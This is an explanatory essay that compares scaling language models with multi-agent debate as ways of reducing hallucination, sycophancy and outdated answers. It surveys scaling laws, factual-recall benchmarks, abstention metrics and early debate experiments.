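# Scaling Alone versus Multi-Agent Debate as Routes to Reliable AI Reasoning

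## Scaling, debate and three sources of error

Scaling and multi-agent debate are two ways of trying to make language models more reliable. Scaling means building a larger model. Multi-agent debate means having several models, or several copies of one model, criticise each other's answers before the user sees one. Researchers try both because language models repeat falsehoods, are persuaded by dishonest arguments and state outdated facts.

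### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have a language model at their core. A very large set of numbers, called parameters, determines how the model processes text. Nobody writes down the rules by which it turns a question into an answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested freely downloadable models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

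Training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. After training, answering a question (inference) uses the parameters without changing them, so a user who corrects a chatbot changes only the prompt, the text the model is working from.

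Developers also have to stop collecting training text at some date, called the model's training cutoff. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's page for one of its models, gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026. The model's newest training data was therefore about five months old at release, and Anthropic will not retire the model before June 2027. Anthropic tells users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack accurate information about anything after their cutoffs. A common remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a company database and adds them to the prompt when the model is answering, but this doesn't update the old facts stored in the model's parameters.

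### Larger models and newer models

In the strict sense, scaling alone means training a model with more parameters, data and compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and letting it answer without looking anything up or being checked by another model. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) note that performance tends to improve predictably as model size, data and compute grow. They think this regularity has persuaded people that scale can fix every kind of failure, and they reject that belief.

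A lot of casual evidence for scaling compares this year's model with last year's. That can't isolate the effect of size, because the newer model usually also has different training data, a different training method and often a different way of answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute (computation spent while answering), rather than from larger models alone. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, use inference compute most heavily.

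Methods matter independently of scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, the pace was 6 points a year.

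Developers' own figures also support this. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts raw text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reproduces some of the numbers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss is not a parameter count, so these pairs don't measure the effect of size directly, but they do show how much two models can diverge after pretraining.

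Size matters much more for stored facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure institution. A model can recall such a fact only if its parameters store it, and earlier research estimates that each parameter can store roughly two to four bits. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. At a fixed size, it rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase would have been about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as general capability per parameter. On broad tests like the MMLU exam, however, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Newer methods therefore improve general skill per parameter, but they don't appear to increase the number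 of facts a model of a given size stores.

All of these findings come from models whose size is public. The leading commercial developers do not disclose parameter counts, and Li's method of inferring them from factual knowledge is accurate only to within a factor of about three. When a new commercial model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, outsiders usually cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to scale.

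A more powerful model also does not necessarily have more recent facts. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current models with input prices from $0.10 to $8 per million tokens, and it gives the same date, June 2026, for all four.

### Peer debate, judged debate and voting

In a peer debate, several model instances, called agents, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote usually decides the final answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) presented the method as a way to improve factual accuracy and reasoning.

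In a judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers. A person or a third model reads the exchange and decides, so the debaters don't have to agree.

In majority voting, a system collects answers that were each produced without access to the others and returns the most common one. When all the answers come from a single model, researchers call this self-consistency.

These methods use different amounts of computation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* that a multi-agent system's computation grows with the total length of the messages its agents write. Three agents that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, while a single model answering once produces one. Nine answers would also be enough for a decent-sized vote, so careful studies use an equal-budget comparison, in which each method may use the same amount of computation,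 counted in generations or tokens.

### Misinformation, bad faith and the passing of time

Misinformation is false content, whether intentional or not, in a model's training data or in the text it receives. For example, the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon appears in many texts, and a chatbot trained on enough of them may repeat it when a child asks. The claim can also enter through the prompt, if the child pastes in an old magazine article that contains it or a retrieval system fetches one.

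A bad-faith argument is one that somebody makes to get a false conclusion accepted. It reaches the model through the prompt. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot that the refund period is ninety days when it is thirty, invents a conversation with the manager, and keeps supplying new reasons until the chatbot agrees. In a debate, the dishonest party may be another model. Unlike a false document, a dishonest arguer can respond with a new argument when one fails. Post-training may make models more susceptible to such arguments. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common technique, rewards the outputs that human raters like, and raters prefer responses that agree with them, according to the review of earlier work in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

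Outdated information was true when the model or document was made but has since become false. For example, a model asked the price of a stamp may accurately repeat last year's price from its source. Retrieval helps if it finds a current page, but it can also find an old one.

For comparing remedies, it is useful to define a hallucination narrowly, as a false statement that a model makes up instead of answering "I don't know". Many writers use the word more broadly and would apply it to most of these errors. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any inaccurate or misleading output that a system presents as fact, and Mohsin and colleagues count noisy and stale training data among its causes. An example of the narrower kind appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told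 it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If it had picked up one widespread false date, it would more likely have repeated that date.

Kalai and colleagues also show that models can hallucinate even when their training data contains no errors. They start from the observation that producing valid statements is, in a sense, harder than recognising them. Any model that generates text can also serve as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a birthday was rare or absent in training, the classifier has little basis for telling the right date from a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once,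 one should expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the data is correct.

The sources of error overlap in practice. A model asked about an election held after its cutoff may name the previous winner, which is outdated information, or make up a new one, which is hallucination.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Models are usually compared by accuracy, the share of questions they get right, but this measure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions a model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so the older model was slightly more accurate. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined to answer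 52%. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about a quarter right and gpt-5-thinking-mini nearly half.

Unlike "I don't know", a wrong answer gives the user no reason to look elsewhere, and its wording rarely signals the error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so tone is a weak guide to whether an answer is correct.

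Accuracy scores also reward guessing, because a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average, so it raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right. In November 2025 GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but guessed less, and it ranked first with a net score of 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100.

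Scores have since risen greatly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, so more than half of its misses are still wrong answers rather than abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Abstaining more can reduce hallucination, but it can go too far. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, and the one that abstained more had a hallucination rate of 30%, compared with 58.7% for the other. However, GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions on the same benchmark, which is too often for a model to be much use.

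Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions does not fully measure reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering, where reliability also covers consistency from one run to the next, robustness to small changes in conditions, the ability to predict failures, and limits on how bad a failure can be. A model that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same 50% accuracy as one with an even chance on every task, but the first scores 1 on the paper's measure of consistency and the second scores 0. Across 15 models that carried out tasks with software tools, the researchers found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

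### Three positions

Advocates of scaling hold that larger models store more facts and reason better, so the surest way to reduce errors is to build a larger model and let it answer alone. Advocates of debate hold that models which read and criticise one another's answers catch mistakes that a single model would miss. Sceptics of debate hold that its gains come mainly from sampling several answers and taking a vote, and that the exchange of arguments adds little.

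## The case for larger models

Advocates of scaling often begin with the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of research, the most effective methods had been general ones that use computation, which keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who want quick results build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps until a simpler method with far more computation overtakes it. Sutton cites the example of a chess program that used massive, deep search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen names search and learning as the main methods that benefit from computation in this way.

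From this point of view, a debate between models looks like those chess programs. Somebody has to decide how many agents take part, how many rounds they get and who picks the winner, and a better model may make all of those choices pointless. The comparison is imperfect because a debate is also a way to use computation, and it can grow as computation gets cheaper. Sutton's argument counts against elaborate hand-designed procedures, but letting several models read one another's answers may or may not be one.

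### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues put numbers on the idea for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. When neither data nor training time held the model back, the loss *L* followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

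*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 1.99 for one with 10 billion. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 9% to 14% between these two sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or 0.84, a fall of 16%. Because each fall starts from a lower loss, the absolute gain gets smaller. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

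The researchers found similar laws for training data and compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used. The general pattern still held, so a developer could estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. However, the laws predict how well a model predicts text, and some of that text is false.

In the current version of the argument, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says the many techniques in a modern AI system are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The evidence is OpenAI's record of loss, which the post calls log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4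 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measures these losses on its own code, so they aren't comparable with the 2020 figures.

Pretraining loss has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is good evidence that pretraining is still improving, but weaker evidence that model size is responsible, because a developer can also lower the loss with better data or a better algorithm.

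### One model doing mathematics

The most impressive recent example of a single model reasoning well is in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to the Xena Project (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

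One would not expect a single prompt to get this far if critics were necessary for hard reasoning. But the result is stronger evidence of the model's ability than of its reliability. The 372 problems are about 9% of those OpenAI tried, and mathematics is unusual because a computer can often confirm a finished proof. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a rental contract has no such check. The use of a single prompt also indicates little about how much computation the model used before it answered.

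Advocates of scaling disagree about whether to count the computation a model uses at answering time. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it presented the time a model spends thinking as a second thing to scale, alongside training. Sutton's chess example fits this broad view, since the program searched during the game. Pachocki's measure is narrower. As overfeed.news reports, OpenAI says that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so on this account reasoning uses what pretraining produced and adds nothing to it. But if any extra computation at answering time counts as scaling, then so does having three models argue for two rounds. An opponent of debate who claims that scaling makes it unnecessary must therefore use "scaling" to mean only making the model itself larger.

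### How much more a larger model knows

The best evidence for size in this strict sense concerns stored facts. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity, 200 to a tier. Some ask for the founding year of a university or museum. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one real paper, system, employer or co-author, so guessing the area correctly earns only half a point. Six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth reference model answers it correctly and the third does not.

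Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, or a little under 5 points per doubling. Size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. The gains depend heavily on how obscure the facts are. A tenfold increase adds only 7 points in the easiest tier, where even small models answer most of the questions correctly, nearly 30 points in the fourth tier, and about 2 in the seventh. Li attributes this pattern to how often facts appear on the web. Because a huge number of facts appear there only rarely, each increase in capacity lets a model store somewhat rarer facts.

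The design favours this result to some extent. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions, those that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, because such questions tend to be ambiguous. But this filter also removes cases that go against the trend. The filter probably doesn't create the trend, because Kandpal and colleagues, whom Li cites, had already found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size in a single family of models.

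Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In these models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token, which makes sense if facts are spread across the whole model. Li also compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode. Thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, about as much as making the model 40% larger, but the benefit disappeared on the rarest facts. Extra reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply missing ones. The same limit should apply to a debate among copies of one model with no access to outside documents.

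*KGHaluBench* tests longer answers. Its software picks a random entry from Wikidata, a public database, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. One automated check compares the answer with a description of the subject to see whether it is about the right thing, and a second looks for the three facts. The researchers gave 25 models ten sets of 150 questions each.

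Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted answers failed the first check, compared with 12% for the large proprietary models. Errors of detail in the remaining answers fell less, from about 52% to 27%. A large model is much more likely to identify the subject of the question correctly, but it still gets many details wrong. Around 40% of the stronger models' answers contained exactly one wrong fact, which readers can easily miss in an otherwise accurate overview.

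The companies behind the large models do not publish their sizes, so that comparison cannot separate the effect of size from everything else those companies do. A comparison of two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, one with 405 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, isolates size better. The larger model got the subject wrong in 11% of attempted answers, against 44% for the smaller one, and its rate of detail errors was 27%, against 52%. The two declined to answer at broadly similar rates, 38% and 31%, so the larger model's lower error rates are not mainly due to declining more often.

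More parameters do not guarantee a better result. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, got the subject wrong in 24% of the answers it attempted, more than twice the rate of the larger Llama model. Kimi K2 declined to answer less than 1% of the questions.

### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

The Kimi result points to the main objection, which is that a model can learn more facts without getting better at recognising which facts it lacks. Li's test can't detect this because it scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero.

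In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson and colleagues counted wrong answers separately from abstentions and told each model that abstaining is better than being wrong. They plotted the results of open models against their parameter counts. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, did not consistently fall. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger models.

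GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and, with a hallucination rate of 26%, gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and, with a hallucination rate of 81%, gave wrong answers to about 49%.

A defender of scaling can fairly reply that the hallucination rate leaves out some of the benefit of size. Suppose a model answers wrongly on 80% of the questions it can't get right, and this rate stays the same as the model grows. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, its wrong answers fall from 64% of all questions to 32%, because there are fewer questions left to get wrong. Errors fall even though the model is no more likely to decline a question it can't get right. But this helps only with facts that a larger model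 will come to know, and not with questions that have no answer.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested that case with programming requests. They wrote 270 that no program can satisfy and 91 similar ones that are possible, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some of the impossible requests contradict a known theorem, such as one for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others mention a software package, feature or product that sounds real but does not exist. A good answer to either kind points out the problem. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it supplied baseless code, even with a warning.

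| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The table gives the share of requests on which models hallucinated. Size helped a lot with theoretical impossibilities and much less with invented names. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, wrote code for all the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For a package called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

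A likely reason is that textbooks state the theorems, so a larger model can learn them like any other fact, but hardly any text states that a particular package doesn't exist. Ruling out a package with certainty would require a nearly complete list of packages, which changes every day. The models did better when a request looked odd. They accepted misspelled names only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript packages.

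The size groups are not perfectly comparable because Dasu and colleagues ran the models up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which stores each parameter with less precision, and ran the larger ones uncompressed. Compression may have worsened the small models' results, in which case the real effect of size is smaller than it appears in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, share a training recipe, and both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on theory (26% against 30%) but about as often on invented names (80% against 79%).

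One model in the study, the 428-billion-parameter reasoning model MiniMax-M3, did substantially better on invented names, hallucinating on 31% of them. But it used up its entire output allowance without answering on 28 of 361 requests, eight of which were possible to fulfill. Reasoning alone was not enough. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which reasons before answering, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that does not reason first.

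Ordinary programming questions produce far fewer invented packages than these traps do, but progress there has also been slow. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the questions from a 2024 study to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In 2024, commercial models averaged 5.2%, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 3.6%. The one new open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 4.8%, whereas open models averaged 21.7% in 2024. Weaker models have improved, but the best result has hardly changed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, since four of the five models have undisclosed parameter counts and the group excludes the companies' most powerful models. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer packages than the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6.

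### Teaching a model to abstain

The obvious reply is to train models to say "I don't know", which works to some degree. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini with little loss of accuracy. Successive versions of Claude Opus show a similar change on Li's questions. Accuracy fell from 73.5% for Opus 4.6 to 61.9% for Opus 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals rather than lost knowledge.

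These changes are harder to credit to scale. Pretraining loss, the quantity in the scaling laws, does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan lists honesty among the things reinforcement learning teaches. Two models with the same number of parameters and the same pretraining loss could therefore behave very differently when they don't know an answer. Strictly speaking, abstention training is an addition to scaling.

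Training a model to abstain when it is unsure may work better on larger models. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that large models could judge fairly well how likely their answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right. Abstention training can build on that ability. But OpenAI, in its essay on why language models hallucinate, points out that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas one that knows a little has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right.

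Whether a model's caution comes from its size or its post-training makes little difference to someone choosing between one model and a debate, because the user gets both together and a debate has to beat the combination. The source does matter for predictions, because if caution comes from post-training, nobody should expect the next tenfold increase in parameters to supply it. Neither size nor post-training guarantees that a model will resist false text in its prompt or persistent argument.

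### Compute and algorithms

Even general ability may owe less to scale than the bitter lesson suggests. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models anywhere. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the 2020 paper, who said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude. The operation count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim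 covers only most of the models.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. A company that kept its training compute constant would still get better models for as long as these efficiency gains continued.

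Compute is still important. In the same essay, Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which needs it for experiments as well as the final training run. Progress from compute is also hard to separate from progress from algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithmic improvements that do little or nothing in small training runs but help in large ones. Sutton would recognise these as methods that make use of computation. Such gains appear in the statistics as better software, but a developer who trained only small models would never have seen them.

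## The case for debate between models

Yilun Du and colleagues at MIT and Google Brain proposed peer debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They were inspired by *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Minsky described the mind as a vast collection of simple processes, which he called agents. He argued that no agent can think by itself, but that together they produce intelligence because they are varied. This is nearly the opposite of Pachocki's view that intelligence comes from one simple process.

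The 2023 method only loosely resembles Minsky's theory. Minsky's agents are mindless and differ from one another, whereas Du's were usually identical copies of one chatbot, each able to answer the question alone.

In the same month, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version with a different purpose, which was to keep a model from sticking to its first answer. Two models are told to disagree, and a third acts as judge.

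### How a peer debate works

In Du and colleagues' method, several agents, usually three, answer the same question independently. The software then copies the other agents' full answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer that uses them as additional advice. Each agent therefore has to check the other solutions and repair its own. The software can repeat this exchange for as many rounds as the user will pay for. The agents usually settle on one answer by the end, and if they don't, a majority vote can decide.

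Suppose three agents get this problem: a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, burns 6 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill? Agent A subtracts 6 from 48, divides 42 by 6 and answers 7. Agent B overlooks the burnt rolls, divides 48 by 6 and answers 8. Agent C miscalculates 4 times 12 as 46, subtracts 6, divides 40 by 6 and answers 6, with 4 rolls left over. A vote at this point would end in a three-way tie.

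The agents now read one another's work. A's solution contains a subtraction that B left out, so B rereads the problem, finds the burnt rolls and changes its answer to 7. C sees that the other two got 48 for the total, redoes the multiplication and also changes to 7. A finds the mistake in each of the other solutions and keeps its answer, so the vote is now unanimous. This works because the agents share their working. B would have had no reason to prefer 7 if it had seen only the answers 7, 8 and 6.

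If C had overlooked the burnt rolls too, A would have faced two agents that agreed on 8 and might have abandoned the right answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier work in which debates among similar models converged on a shared majority view.

Real debates are messier than the bakery example. One of Du's problems asks how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent gave the correct answer, 595, and the other gave 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent fixed its number of rubies but kept a wrong rule for the emeralds, which gave 560. It needed another round to reach 595. In a problem about a toy factory, one agent moved from 2 toys an hour to the correct answer, 18, after the first exchange, but after the next exchange both agents settled on 3.6.

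Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers had trained the model on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### The first results

Du and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model of the time, on six tasks, mainly with three agents and two rounds of debate. Three tasks tested reasoning: evaluating expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, solving school word problems from GSM8K, and choosing good moves in 300 grandmaster chess games. The other three tested factual accuracy: writing short biographies of 524 computer scientists, answering MMLU exam questions, and naming a square to which a chess piece could legally move. The arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and legal-move tasks had only 100 questions each.

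The researchers compared debate with a single agent that answered once and with a single agent that reviewed and revised its own answer (reflection). On the reasoning tasks, they also compared debate with majority voting.

| Task | Single agent | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Chess move quality (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
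| Biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 38.8% | not tested | 45.2% |

Debate scored highest on every task. It beat voting by almost 13 points on arithmetic, but its 4-point lead on GSM8K could easily be chance, since each of the two scores had an uncertainty of nearly 4 points. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the vote used three answers per question, whereas they count nine in a debate of this length.

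Du and colleagues left voting out of the factual tasks because the answers were hard to compare. This is a good reason for biographies but a poor one for MMLU, where every answer is a letter from A to D. The factual results therefore show that debate beat a single agent, but not whether voting would have done as well.

Another weakness of the biography scores is that ChatGPT checked each biography only for consistency with a list of known facts. The researchers acknowledge that this method can't catch a false statement about something missing from the list, so an agent could invent a prize without lowering its score. The gain from 66.0% to 73.8% is therefore better evidence that debate corrected errors about the listed facts than that it reduced hallucination.

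The strongest evidence for the exchange itself comes from debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one. Voting can't do this because it only selects among the answers the agents already gave. In one example, ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had to work out the total time to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if a 20-minute restart 40% of the way through forces the download to begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. Du and colleagues report many such cases but don't say how often they occur.

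These experiments don't establish why debate helped. There are four main explanations, and each depends on a different assumption.

### Drafts that disagree

A model that is guessing often guesses differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in the biographies, where agents disagreed about facts the underlying model was unsure of and tended to drop them as the debate went on. But when all the agents gave the same fact at the start, it was very hard to argue one out of it. The researchers suggest that ease of persuasion might be a way to measure a model's confidence. Asking the agents how confident they were was much less useful, because they reported high confidence in everything.

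This explanation assumes that errors vary between drafts while correct answers stay the same. That is plausible for a made-up birthday but much less so for the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, which a model may repeat in every draft.

Debate can also hide useful disagreement. Three agents that first give different birthdays for the same person may all settle on one date, and a user who sees only the final answer won't know that they disagreed. Du and colleagues observed that agents would confidently affirm a shared answer even when it was wrong. When the model lacks a fact, it would be better to stop after the first drafts and abstain.

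### Checking a proposed answer

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633. If checking an answer is easier than producing one, an agent that failed to find the answer may still recognise it in another agent's draft. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates this gap to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. It also mentions P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

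*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when a question has many correct answers. For example, naming one employee of a large company is easier than finding out whether a particular stranger works there.

Facts are a difficult case. Thinking harder won't help an agent confirm a date it never stored, although the agent may recognise a date it couldn't recall. *The Future of Facts* discusses an earlier experiment that found no gap between producing and checking answers on one set of factual questions, but argues that this doesn't rule out a gap for facts in general.

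If debate helped mainly because answers are easy to check, its gains should be larger in mathematics than on factual questions. Du's results fit this prediction only loosely. Debate scored about 15 points higher than a single agent on arithmetic, but its gain on MMLU (7 points) was nearly as large as its gain on GSM8K (8 points). MMLU also mixes recall with reasoning, so it is an imperfect test of factual recall.

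### Assigned opposition

Liang and colleagues argue that once a model is confident in an answer, it stops producing new ideas when it reflects on that answer, even if the answer is wrong. They call this "degeneration of thought". To counter it, they set up a debate between two debaters and a judge. One debater gives an answer, and the software tells the other that it disagrees and must provide its reasons and its own answer. After each round, the judge ends the debate or lets it continue, up to three rounds.

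In one test problem, a small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius, and the solver must find how many times the small circle turns. The correct answer is 4. The small circle turns three times because the large circumference is three times its own, and once more because it travels around the large circle. When GPT-3.5 reviewed the obvious but wrong answer of 3, it replied that it had understood the problem and used the right formula. In the debate, the opposing side pointed out the missing turn.

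On 200 trick questions of this sort, GPT-3.5 alone got 26.0% right. Reflection raised this to 27.5%, voting to 29.5% and debate to 37.0%. The more powerful GPT-4, answering alone, got 51.0%, so a better model helped more than a debate between weaker ones. But GPT-3.5 with debate did better than GPT-4 alone at translating Chinese sentences with ambiguous words, such as one that literally describes "eating up" an enemy division. Human raters gave the translations average scores of 3.78 and 3.41 out of 5, respectively.

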